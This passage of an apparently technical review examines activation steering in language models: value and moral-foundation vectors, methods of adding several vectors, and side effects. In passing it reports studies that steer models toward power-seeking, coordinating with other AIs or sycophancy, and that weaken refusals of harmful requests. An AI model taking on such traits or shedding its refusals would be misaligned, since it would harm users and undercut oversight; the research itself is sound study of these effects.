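Yu and colleagues tested each vector by measuring the hidden states for Reddit posts along it. Posts that people had labeled with a foundation scored higher on that foundation's vector than posts about social norms did, for all five foundations in all seven base models (models that have had only the initial text-prediction training). Yu and colleagues took this as support for the view that morality has several distinct dimensions rather than being all about harm.

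The separation was modest, however. Even at the layer that separated the posts best, the median AUROC across base models was 0.61 for authority, the most clearly separated foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty. Guessing would give 0.5. The posts overlap heavily, so each foundation's direction would make a poor classifier for ordinary text on its own.

The loyalty and authority foundations were also hard to tell apart in all 14 models, with posts about the two separated by only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory traditionally groups fairness with care. If the steering vectors overlap as much as the posts do, adding the loyalty and authority vectors would mostly strengthen one concern instead of combining two.

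A moral foundation's vector can itself combine several narrower concepts. In four models, Yu and colleagues found the sparse-autoencoder features whose directions were most similar to each foundation's vector, then used another language model to describe the texts that activated them. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, the features closest to care included separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress, and those closest to authority included ones for government regulation and for roles in a hierarchy. In the base version, two features linked to sanctity responded to texts about the Christian education of children, so steering toward sanctity might also steer toward Christianity.

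A sum of similar features can replace a moral foundation's vector for steering. Yu and colleagues added up the directions of the ten features most similar to the foundation's vector, rescaled the sum to length 1 and steered with that instead. Answers to a questionnaire about moral foundations moved at least as much as with the original vector in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation. We would expect this if care, for example, is a sum of more specific concerns. But they chose the features for their similarity to the original vector, so the sum was bound to point in roughly the same direction. They also didn't compare the combined effect with the ten separate effects, so the experiment doesn't show whether those effects add.

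Steering with a single foundation's vector changed questionnaire scores almost linearly. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in scores as the steering strength changed. The added vector was never longer than 20% of the length of a typical hidden state, and we would expect effects to add when steering is this weak. The result somewhat overstates how linear the response is, because Yu and colleagues chose the steering layer from among those with a linear response whenever such layers existed.

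### Twenty values on a circle

Moral foundations theory gives little indication of how far apart its categories should be. But the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. One version has 20 values, so neighbors are 18° apart. In order around the circle, they cover independence, excitement, pleasure, achievement, power, reputation, security, tradition, conformity, humility, care for one's own group ("benevolence") and concern for everyone and for nature ("universalism"), which is next to independence. Some of these are split into several values.

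In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors follow this arrangement. For each of 20 values, they used 200 questions, each with one answer that expresses the value and one intended to be neutral. They computed a steering vector for each value with each of seven methods, then subtracted each method's average vector from its 20 vectors. They then compared the cosine similarity between each pair of vectors with the cosine of the angle between the two values on Schwartz's circle.

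The table shows the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the base model chose the answer expressing a value when steered toward that value.

| Method | Match with circle, base | Match with circle, instruction-tuned | Gain from steering, base |
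|---|---|---|---|
| *Vectors from hidden states* | | | |
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| *Vectors optimized on behavior* | | | |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

CAA's correlation of 0.46 is clear evidence of some agreement with the circle, but the theory accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. A perfect match would be surprising, since people's answers also fit the circle only approximately.

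The last three methods look for a vector that makes the model give the desired answers, regardless of how it relates to the model's own representation of the value. None of their correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet OPT's vectors steered about as well as those of SphericalSteer and ODESteer. Two vectors can therefore work equally well for the same value but relate quite differently to the vectors for other values. Researchers can't learn what adding two vectors will do by testing each one alone.

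The pattern held in several checks. CAA's correlation was 0.44 when the researchers used new examples and 0.46 when another model rewrote all the questions and answers. It fell to 0.32 when they favored examples labeled with only one value, so part of the similarity between neighboring values may come from arguments that express both. However, the correlation for the unsteered hidden states also fell.

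Abootorabi and colleagues also tested a six-part version of moral foundations theory, which sorts the foundations into two groups, and found that vectors from the same group were more similar than vectors from different groups. This result can be consistent with the finding that fairness is closer to authority than to care. Six of the seven within-group pairs came from the group that contains loyalty and authority, so strong similarities in that group could produce the result almost by themselves.

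### What a sum gives to each value

If the vectors followed Schwartz's circle exactly, we could calculate the result of adding any two values. Let u and v be vectors of length 1 at an angle θ. Measured along u, their sum is

u·(u + v) = u·u + u·v = 1 + cos θ

and it is the same along v. Each value therefore receives the 1 that the researcher intended, plus cos θ from the other vector.

| Pair of values | Angle | Each value receives |
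|---|---|---|
| Caring and concern for equality | 18° | 1.95 |
| Caring and objectivity | 72° | 1.31 |
| Dependability and objectivity | 90° | 1.00 |
| Caring and dominance | 180° | 0.00 |

Adding the vectors for two neighboring values gives a sum nearly twice as long as either, so a strength that was safe for one vector could be too much for the sum. Vectors at right angles do not interfere with each other. Opposite vectors cancel completely, so a reply expressing both values would have the same hidden state as a reply expressing neither. But people can express two opposite values at once, for example when a parent forbids a child to go out in a storm.

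Adding two values can boost the values between them on the circle more than the two themselves. Objectivity, which this version of the theory defines as the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view, is the closest value on the circle to honesty. A researcher who wants a model to be honest and kind might add objectivity to caring, which would give each a boost of 1.31. Protecting nature lies halfway between the two, 36° from each, so it would get 2 cos 36° = 1.62. Equality and tolerance, the other two values in between, would each get 1.54.

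This happens because an exact circle fits in a plane, so two numbers determine the readings for all 20 values, and a researcher can't set each value independently. Nearly perpendicular vectors would allow much more control. The theory describes which values people tend to hold together, and if a model copied those tendencies perfectly, it would be hard to steer toward an unusual combination of values.

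Probes that cancel the overlap between caring and objectivity would each read exactly 1 from the sum, as in the earlier example of honesty and tact, so a reading of 1.31 doesn't mean that the two concepts interact.

Real vectors have thousands of dimensions and follow the circle only loosely, so the table illustrates how angles work and should not be read as a set of predictions. Researchers can easily measure the angle between two particular vectors, and should use that measurement instead of the theoretical angle.

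### Effects on neighbors and opposites

To test whether these angles matter for behavior, Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model toward each value and measured how often it chose answers that expressed each of the other 19. Some vectors strongly affect every value, and some values are easy to increase with any vector, so the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change.

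With vectors from hidden states, the remaining effects tended to fall with distance around the circle. The rank correlation between closeness and effect ranged across methods from 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama 3.1 8B. With vectors optimized on behavior, it was 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and negative in Llama. Each correlation uses ten averages, one for each distance, so the exact values are not very reliable, but the correlations for the two groups of methods did not overlap.

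Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as raising compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. Because they had subtracted the averages, however, a value counts as "suppressed" if it falls or rises less than usual. Steering toward caring could make answers that favor dominance more common and still count as suppressing them.

They had also subtracted the average of the 20 vectors before comparing angles, which affects what we can infer about addition. Suppose that before subtraction each vector is the sum of a part on the circle and a part common to all the values, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The cosine between two of these vectors is (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is their angle on the circle. The vectors for opposite values are then at right angles, not 180° apart. Adding the vectors for caring and dominance, which are opposites, cancels the circle parts but doubles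 the common part.

The part that the vectors share may have little to do with values in this benchmark. Most of the questions ask about a proposal, and the answer that expresses the value argues for it. The "neutral" answer typically raises an objection, such as that the proposal costs too much or that existing rules are enough. All 20 vectors could therefore contain a direction for supporting proposals. Adding the caring and dominance vectors together might then make a model agree to more things without making it more caring or domineering.

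### Values with and without a prompt

The way a researcher gets a model to express a value can add another component that value vectors share. A model may express benevolence from its training, without instructions, or because it was prompted to prioritize benevolence. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, computed separate vectors for these two cases, which they call intrinsic and prompted.

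The researchers collected answers to 26,334 real user questions, with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction) to prioritize one of ten Schwartz values. Another language model judged whether each answer expressed the value. In each condition, the vector was the difference in means between answers that expressed the value and answers that did not.

The two vectors for a value overlapped, but neither could fully replace the other. Han and colleagues tested the differences by removing from each vector its component along the other, using the same projection as Widdows's rule for negating words. The table shows how much steering raised the target value in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten values and five languages.

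| Vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted component | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic component | 1.62 | 0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept most of its effect, while the intrinsic vector lost most of its own. In free answers, both lost about half. The prompted vector's extra strength may therefore have more to do with answering questionnaires than with expressing values in ordinary text.

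The part that the intrinsic and prompted vectors share seems to represent the values themselves. Han and colleagues found the main direction shared by each value's two vectors, and the ten directions formed groups much like those on Schwartz's circle. Two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation between them. The model was instruction-tuned, so the circle evidently persists after instruction tuning, though it was fainter in the CAA vectors for Qwen3.5-9B. The differences between the intrinsic and prompted vectors did not form a circle.

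Han and colleagues subtracted each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted vector and found that the differences pointed in a similar direction for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476 between them. Steering along the mean of these differences made models follow instructions more, including instructions to comply with harmful requests. It also improved their use of the required gender in translations, a task unrelated to values. It did not help much with tasks the models were bad at, such as strict formatting. A vector labeled "benevolence" can therefore partly represent following the prompt's instructions.

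Adding prompted vectors accumulates this tendency to follow instructions. If the ten differences each had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, their sum would have length √10, or about 3.2. With an average cosine of 0.476, the length would be √(10 + 90 × 0.476), or about 7.3. Values on opposite sides of the circle would again cancel, and much of what remained would be the tendency to follow instructions.

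Intrinsic vectors avoid most of this and produced slightly more varied text, but they steer less strongly. When Han and colleagues steered toward achievement, frequent words in the replies included "work" and "project" with the intrinsic vector, but "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. The prompted vector without its intrinsic component gave especially repetitive replies, in which only 20% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 36% for the full intrinsic vector. An honesty vector from a prompt such as "You value honesty" could likewise do more to make a model talk about honesty than to make it honest.

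## Adding several steering vectors at once

Someone who wants a model to give feedback that is both honest and kind will usually have computed an honesty vector and a kindness vector separately, with a layer and strength that work for each vector on its own. Both vectors can be added to a model in several ways, and researchers who used different methods have reached opposite conclusions about whether addition works.

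### Ways to add

Let v₁, v₂, … be the steering vectors for n concepts, and α₁, α₂, … their steering strengths. The simplest method adds all of them at one layer:

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) uses this sum as a baseline. It sets the strength to 3 for every behavior because that value worked for single behaviors.

Equal strengths don't mean equal influence, because the vectors can differ in length. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found that the longest trait vector at one layer of Llama-3.2-3B was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, and that which trait had the longest vector changed with depth. One remedy is to rescale every vector to length 1 and add their average, with a single strength α:

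h' = h + (α/n)(v₁/|v₁| + v₂/|v₂| + … + vₙ/|vₙ|)

Dividing by n limits the total steering strength, but each concept's share shrinks as more concepts are added. At a fixed α, each vector is scaled by α/2 with two concepts and α/4 with four.

A third method adds each vector at its own layer. If steering for concept k works best at layer Lₖ, the researcher adds αₖvₖ only there. The later vector is then added to a hidden state that the earlier one has already changed, so the effects may not sum.

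Researchers can also make the vectors orthogonal, or perpendicular, before adding them. For two concepts, they remove from the second vector whatever it shares with the first, as in Widdows's rule for negation:

v₂⊥ = v₂ − (v₂·v₁ / v₁·v₁) v₁

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂⊥

Orthogonalizing treats the two concepts unequally. For vectors of length 1 with cosine c, a plain sum gives each concept a share of 1 + c, as it did for pairs of Schwartz values. The orthogonalized sum gives the first concept exactly 1 and the second 1 + c − c². Ghasemi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone. Orthogonalizing would reduce the second one's overshoot by cutting its share from 1.46 to 1.25. The vectors for a concise and an expert tone opposed each other, with a cosine of −0.45, so orthogonalizing would raise the first concept's share from 0.55 to 1 but lower the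 second's from 0.55 to 0.35.

### Mixed early results

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, combined five vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, short-sightedness, wealth-seeking and political sycophancy. They tried sums and averages, with and without individually tuned strengths. The combined vectors substantially shifted only short-sightedness in the intended direction, and most of the effect on wealth-seeking disappeared. When they added each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15, short-sightedness and wealth-seeking shifted about as much as when each was steered alone. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration remained unreliable. Sycophancy never shifted, but its vector had hardly worked alone either.

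Results with two vectors were better. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) summed vectors they had optimized on behavior and scored the answers from 1 to 4. The power-seeking vector raised power-seeking from 1.67 to 2.38, and adding the wealth-seeking vector raised it to 2.67. They described this as synergy, but if the wealth-seeking vector alone raises power-seeking by 0.29, the two effects simply add. The published scores don't include that vector's effect on power-seeking on its own.

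Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, avoided summing vectors because of the failures van der Weij and colleagues reported. They added the vectors for two instructions, such as writing in lowercase and avoiding a certain word, at separate layers of Phi-3, and compliance with both improved. They expected conflicting instructions to be harder. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered Mistral 7B towards a language and towards safety or formality at the same time, adding vectors to the output of every attention head. The best strength depended on the property, so they adjusted it as the model generated text.

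These experiments differ in the number of vectors, the behaviors, the layers and how the researchers computed the vectors. Each used only one or two models, so they couldn't show which difference mattered.

### Thirty-six traits

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) ran a broader test, with vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they tried layers 16 and 20 at a range of strengths, then kept the setting that expressed the trait most strongly among those with average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. Other language models scored trait expression and coherence.

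They then steered with two vectors at a time, using the same kind of prompts. The table shows the average change in a trait's score compared with steering for that trait alone. The single-vector scores averaged about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

| Method | Qwen, change in expression | Qwen, coherence | Llama, change in expression | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized sum | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
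| Own layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Some of this decline would occur even if the effects added perfectly, because averaging two tuned vectors halves the strength of each. For the unit vectors, Subbiah and colleagues set α to twice the average length of the trait vectors at that layer. With two traits, each vector was therefore added at about its natural length, a strength of roughly 1, while the search for the best single-vector strength had mostly covered values from 1 to 5. Weak steering would explain why these outputs expressed the traits poorly but stayed so coherent.

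The first two methods kept the vectors at full strength, and the text became incoherent. Many of the single vectors were probably already close to the coherence limit, because the search favored the strongest expression within that limit. Adding a second vector of similar strength could easily exceed it. The researcher can weaken each vector or risk incoherent text, and none of the five methods avoided this trade-off in both models.

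With four vectors, most methods scored zero or below for trait expression on a scale from −2 to 2. When Subbiah and colleagues averaged unit vectors, coherence rose with the number of traits. We would expect this if each trait's share of the average was shrinking, and they suggest that α needs retuning whenever the number of traits changes.

The four-vector test also used different tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails. Even single vectors often did much worse on these tasks than on the short questions used to compute them. Vectors for second-person narration and for headers transferred badly in both models, while the tweet-style vector worked much better than it had on the short questions. More traits lost strength in summaries than in emails, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. The collapse with four vectors therefore reflects both the combination of vectors and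 the change of tasks, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Most of the 36 traits are also stylistic, such as rhyme, emojis and bullet points. The closest to a value concept are probably "sharply critical" and "intensely emotional". Ghasemi and colleagues tested traits nearer to values: deception, evil, empathy, sycophancy and humor. For every combination, they used the largest steering strength that kept the text coherent. The table shows how much a plain sum of the vectors raised the average score for the target traits from its unsteered level, on a scale from 0 to 10.

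| Model | One vector | Two vectors | Three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

If a model tolerates a push of a certain total length, two perpendicular vectors of equal length can each be 71% of that length, and three can each be 58%. The two-vector result for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% of the single-vector gain, fits this well, but the collapse in Qwen does not. Some pairs, such as evil and empathy, are hard to express together, but that can't be the main reason for the collapse, because a method that rotates the hidden state instead of adding to it raised the two-trait score in Qwen by 1.78.

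### Answering briefly in another language

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, suspected that adding vectors had failed in earlier work because of badly chosen layers and strengths. They steered four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on three attributes: the language of the answer, conciseness, and one related to refusal. The language vector was the average hidden state for instructions in the target language minus the average for English ones. For conciseness, they compared instructions with and without a request such as "Be concise". They rescaled every vector to length 1.

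They first tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best at the earliest layer (layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B) and conciseness steering at the second (layer 14). Language steering almost never worked at the last layer. They then added the vectors at the same time, each at its own layer and with the strength that had worked alone.

The score for language plus conciseness was the harmonic mean of three measures: how often answers were in the target language, how much shorter they were than unsteered answers, and how relevant they were. One low score reduces a harmonic mean sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

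The combination made models give short answers in the requested language, but on average it scored below a prompt that asked for both, and results varied considerably between languages. One of the published successes is a German reply to a question about how vaccines work and what herd immunity is. The reply says that vaccines protect against infection, so there is no illness and no pain. It never mentions herd immunity and contains grammatical mistakes.

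Language combined better with the refusal-related attribute, and steering both together beat prompting on average in all four models. Steering all three attributes at once also beat prompting, though the results varied more between languages. But prompting is a weak baseline here because models often refuse these requests when only prompted.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kang and colleagues suggest that their vectors combined well because they were almost perpendicular. Subbiah and colleagues made vectors perpendicular on purpose and still saw large losses. The two results are compatible if being perpendicular is necessary but not sufficient for vectors to combine well. The orthogonalizing experiment was also a limited test. It changed the vectors only when both traits had the same best layer, and was otherwise identical to giving each vector its own layer. If the style vectors were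 already nearly perpendicular, there was also little overlap to remove. Orthogonalizing gave the smallest loss in Llama, but its 3.2-point advantage over separate layers is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

The choice of layer could matter more. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, but Subbiah and colleagues tested no layer earlier than 16, while Kang and colleagues' vectors worked best at layers 6 and 14. When two traits had the same best layer, Subbiah and colleagues also moved one vector down a layer without retuning its strength. Putting the vectors in separate layers was not enough by itself, since that method lost about as much as their others. It is still unknown whether using earlier layers would have prevented this loss.

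Differences in strength explain only part of the disagreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, Kang and colleagues added a language vector of length 4 and a conciseness vector of length 6. The unit-vector method of Subbiah and colleagues added a vector of length about 2 for each trait at layer 16 and 4 at layer 20. This difference supports the view that the unit-vector method's losses came largely from weak steering. But Subbiah and colleagues' other methods used stronger vectors and produced incoherent text, so increasing the strength would not have fully solved the problem.

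The kind of trait probably also matters. Subbiah and colleagues found that the easiest traits to steer were those that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Language and length also apply to the whole answer, and a program can measure both without judging style. A pair like "formal" and "step-by-step" would be fairer to compare with language and conciseness than a pair that includes rhyme.

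The studies also define success differently. Subbiah and colleagues measured how much of a trait's expression remained when they added a second vector, while Kang and colleagues mainly tested whether the combination worked better than a prompt. A drop in a trait's score from 75 to 55 would be a failure by the first standard but could be a success by the second. This difference doesn't fully explain Kang and colleagues' better results, because they also made some comparisons with single vectors. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the refusal-related vector to the language vector lowered the success score for only two languages, German and Russian.

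Applying Subbiah and colleagues' tests to the three attributes would settle much of this, as would retuning the 36 style vectors in pairs with earlier layers included.

### Do perpendicular vectors combine better?

Kang and colleagues call their suggestion a conjecture, and their evidence for it is thin. Of the language vectors, German and Russian overlapped most with the refusal-related vector. The language and conciseness vectors also overlapped slightly, and that pair combined less reliably. However, both overlaps appeared in late layers, and the researchers had added the vectors in early and middle layers. Nearly all the cosines were also close to zero, so the study couldn't show what happens when vectors overlap heavily.

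Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tested a much wider range of cosines in Llama 2 7B Chat. They steered with two vectors at many combinations of strengths and measured how much the log-odds of the first behavior varied as they changed the second vector's strength. This variation would be zero if the second vector had no effect on the first behavior. The table shows the variation for wealth-seeking.

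| Second behavior | Cosine with wealth-seeking | Variation, plain addition | Variation, orthogonal coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Corrigibility | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Vectors closer to perpendicular interfered only slightly less. The short-sightedness vector is almost perpendicular to the wealth-seeking one, yet it disturbed wealth-seeking nearly three-quarters as much as the power-seeking vector did. The angle between two steering vectors describes only the layer where the researcher adds them, and later layers may still use both to produce the same answer.

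The last column comes from a different way of making vectors orthogonal. Ogasawara and colleagues describe the hidden state by how much of each steering vector it contains, after allowing for the overlap between the vectors:

h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + the rest

They then replace z₁ and z₂ with chosen values. The method needs both the change of coordinates and the replacement. Adding 1 to z₁ and converting back just gives h + v₁, which is ordinary addition. But for short-sightedness, setting the amount without changing coordinates worked just as well (0.23), so the improvement there had little to do with orthogonality.

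The coordinates mattered more for pairs with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87. Without them, setting one amount partly undid the other. The behavior that Ogasawara and colleagues set first varied by 0.98 on average, and the one they set second by only 0.36. With the new coordinates, the figure was 0.83 in either order. Orthogonalizing made the order irrelevant and spread the interference evenly, but it unexpectedly raised the average across the two orders from 0.67 to 0.83. Plain addition gave 1.51.

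### Interference that adds

Two vectors can interfere with each other even when their effects add. Ogasawara and colleagues wanted a model that was warm but not sycophantic, as a therapist should be. They subtracted a sycophancy vector, added a warmth vector, and measured how often the model chose answers that showed each trait.

| | Unsteered | Less sycophancy | More warmth | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
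| Sycophantic answers | 85.0% | 46.0% | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Warm answers | 61.5% | 26.5% | 66.0% | 30.0% |

They describe the last column as interference because warmth ended far below its starting level. But the interaction term for warmth is 30.0 − 26.5 − 66.0 + 61.5 = −1 percentage point, or about −0.02 in log-odds. Subtracting the sycophancy vector alone lowered warmth by 35 points, adding the warmth vector alone raised it by 4.5, and the combined effect was roughly the sum of the two. The interaction for sycophancy was larger, at 6 points. A better rule for combining the vectors would not prevent the drop in warmth, because subtracting the sycophancy vector reduces warmth on its own.

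Setting both traits in the orthogonal coordinates raised warm answers to 43%, still well below the original 61.5%, without bringing any sycophancy back. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect the shortfall comes from the examples used to compute the vectors, since hardly any were warm without also being sycophantic. A difference in means can't separate two traits that nearly always occur together in the data.

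### Steering toward a person's values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, summed value vectors to make a model's advice reflect what a particular person cares about. A 57-item questionnaire scored each person on 19 Schwartz values, relative to that person's own average. They used 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict.

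For each request, a language model rates how relevant every value is, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the person's score and steers toward the two values with the highest products. Suppose someone scores 1.2 for caring, 0.8 for achievement and 1.5 for tradition, and the request is fully relevant to the first two but only half relevant to tradition. The products are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.75, so the system adds the vectors for caring and achievement:

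h' = h + α(v_caring + v_achievement)

Poole and Jahanbakhsh added the two vectors to overlapping ranges of layers, 15 to 20 and 16 to 21. They stopped at two because additional vectors diluted each value's effect and made the text less stable, much as Subbiah and colleagues found with writing styles.

They compared steering with fine-tuning, training a small add-on to the model's weights for each value. In the table, "match" is the rank correlation between the person's priorities and the values a language model found in the advice. "Logic" is another model's 1-to-5 rating of the reasoning.

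| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, match | Llama-3.1-8B, logic | Qwen3-8B, match | Qwen3-8B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.07 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 | 0.34 | 3.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.38 | 3.70 | 0.25 | 3.98 |
| Prompt naming the values | 0.37 | 3.81 | 0.54 | 3.49 |
| Prompt and steering | 0.48 | 3.16 | 0.54 | 2.74 |
| Prompt and fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 | 0.59 | 3.30 |

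Adding two vectors together clearly moved the advice toward the person's values. In Llama, this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning but lowered the logic score more. In Qwen, steering alone beat fine-tuning, but adding steering to the prompt didn't change how well the advice matched the person's values, and it lowered the logic score by 0.74. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had tuned the steering less carefully for Qwen, so a better setting might exist.

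The fine-tuned version also combines its two add-ons linearly, so the comparison doesn't test addition against an alternative. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that both methods assume the values are independent, and that values in tension might partly cancel. They did not report results for each vector alone, so a good match could come from both values or mostly from one. The match was worst for people who put power, status or achievement first, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute to the model's prosocial defaults. If one of the two values is harder to steer a model toward, an equally weighted sum will tend to express the other.

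## What else changes when one behaviour is steered

A single steering vector often changes behavior that the researcher meant to leave alone. These side effects are a useful test of addition because they can be measured without combining vectors. If honesty, tact and political leaning were separate parts of a sum, and later layers used each part separately, steering a model toward honesty would not change its tact or political answers.

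Requiring that steering one behaviour leave others unchanged is a stricter test than requiring that the effects of vectors add up. When Ogasawara and colleagues subtracted a sycophancy vector, the model became much less warm, yet the combined effect with a warmth vector was almost exactly the sum of this loss and the warmth vector's small gain. A side effect shows that two behaviours are not separate, but explaining why takes further evidence.

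### Measuring side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects across nine groups of behavior, using 18 data sets. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The aims were less hallucination (making up facts or contradicting a supplied text), less demographic bias, and fewer refusals of harmful requests, the last as a test of how robust the refusals are. With every score on a scale from 0 to 1, they defined

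effectiveness = average over the target's tests of (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered)

entanglement = √(average over all other tests of (steered − unsteered)²)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 gives an effectiveness of 0.5. Entanglement measures the size of the side effects and gives large changes extra weight. If steering changes four other scores by −0.20, 0.02, −0.02 and 0, the entanglement is 0.10, although the average size of the changes is 0.06.

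The table shows entanglement in percentage points, combined over models and methods.

| Steering target | Social behaviors | Moral judgment | Honesty and factuality | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | 12.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Less hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Less bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

Steering worsened scores by up to 76% on the social behaviours, which are sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong conversations. Weakening refusals lowered scores for commonsense moral judgment by up to 26%, though the drop varied greatly between models.

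Steering against hallucination moved answers to political questions by up to 25% to the right in Llama and 28% to the left in Gemma. A link between the meanings of hallucination and political leaning is unlikely to reverse from one model to another, so the side effect must depend on how each model represents these concepts or on the particular vector. The choice of vector matters, because two methods for making Llama invent fewer facts had opposite effects on how often it contradicted a supplied text.

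Siu and colleagues also steered toward better moral judgment, the target closest to a value concept. Llama's moral judgment scores rose by up to 21%. With two of the methods, Llama also contradicted supplied texts less often but invented more facts. These methods also made it more biased, although someone who considers fairness part of morality would expect bias to fall.

The entanglement formula treats improvements and losses alike. When the researchers separated them, leaving out political answers, harmful changes made up 60% of the nonzero changes but 84% of the squared total, because they tended to be larger. Part of the imbalance may come from high starting scores, which leave more room to fall than to rise. As with other probabilities, comparisons between groups also depend on the scale used.

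Siu and colleagues suggest that these patterns may arise because models store more concepts than they have perpendicular directions, so that moving along one direction disturbs others, but they present this as an untested hypothesis. Only three of their five methods add a vector, so the results are better evidence about whether behaviors are separate than about whether vectors add. Another language model judged the social behaviors from short replies, and its agreement with people on such judgments is only moderate to good.

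Fine-tuning also has side effects. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found strong spillover between seemingly unrelated traits after fine-tuning. For example, training a model to be spiteful changed its style of reasoning far more than training its style of reasoning changed how spiteful it was.

### When A raises B but B lowers A

One-sided effects are common in steering too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered two Gemma models and a Qwen model toward about 50 behaviours each and scored the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a reliable side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering with random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

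A single pattern, mostly a trade-off between long, explanatory answers and short ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. If vectors for initiative and depth of explanation share a component that lengthens answers, steering with either will raise the other's score, much as vectors for honesty and kindness might share a component for approval. But about half of the reliable side effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern.

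When steering each of two behaviours reliably changed the other, the two side effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. For example, steering the smaller Gemma model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects when they differ. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

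These reversals can occur even in a perfectly additive model, so they don't by themselves show that addition fails. Suppose the first number in the hidden state determines how thorough the model is, and the second determines how much uncertainty it discloses.

| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness, (1, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Uncertainty, (−1, 1) | −1 | +1 |
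| Both, (0, 2) | 0 | +2 |

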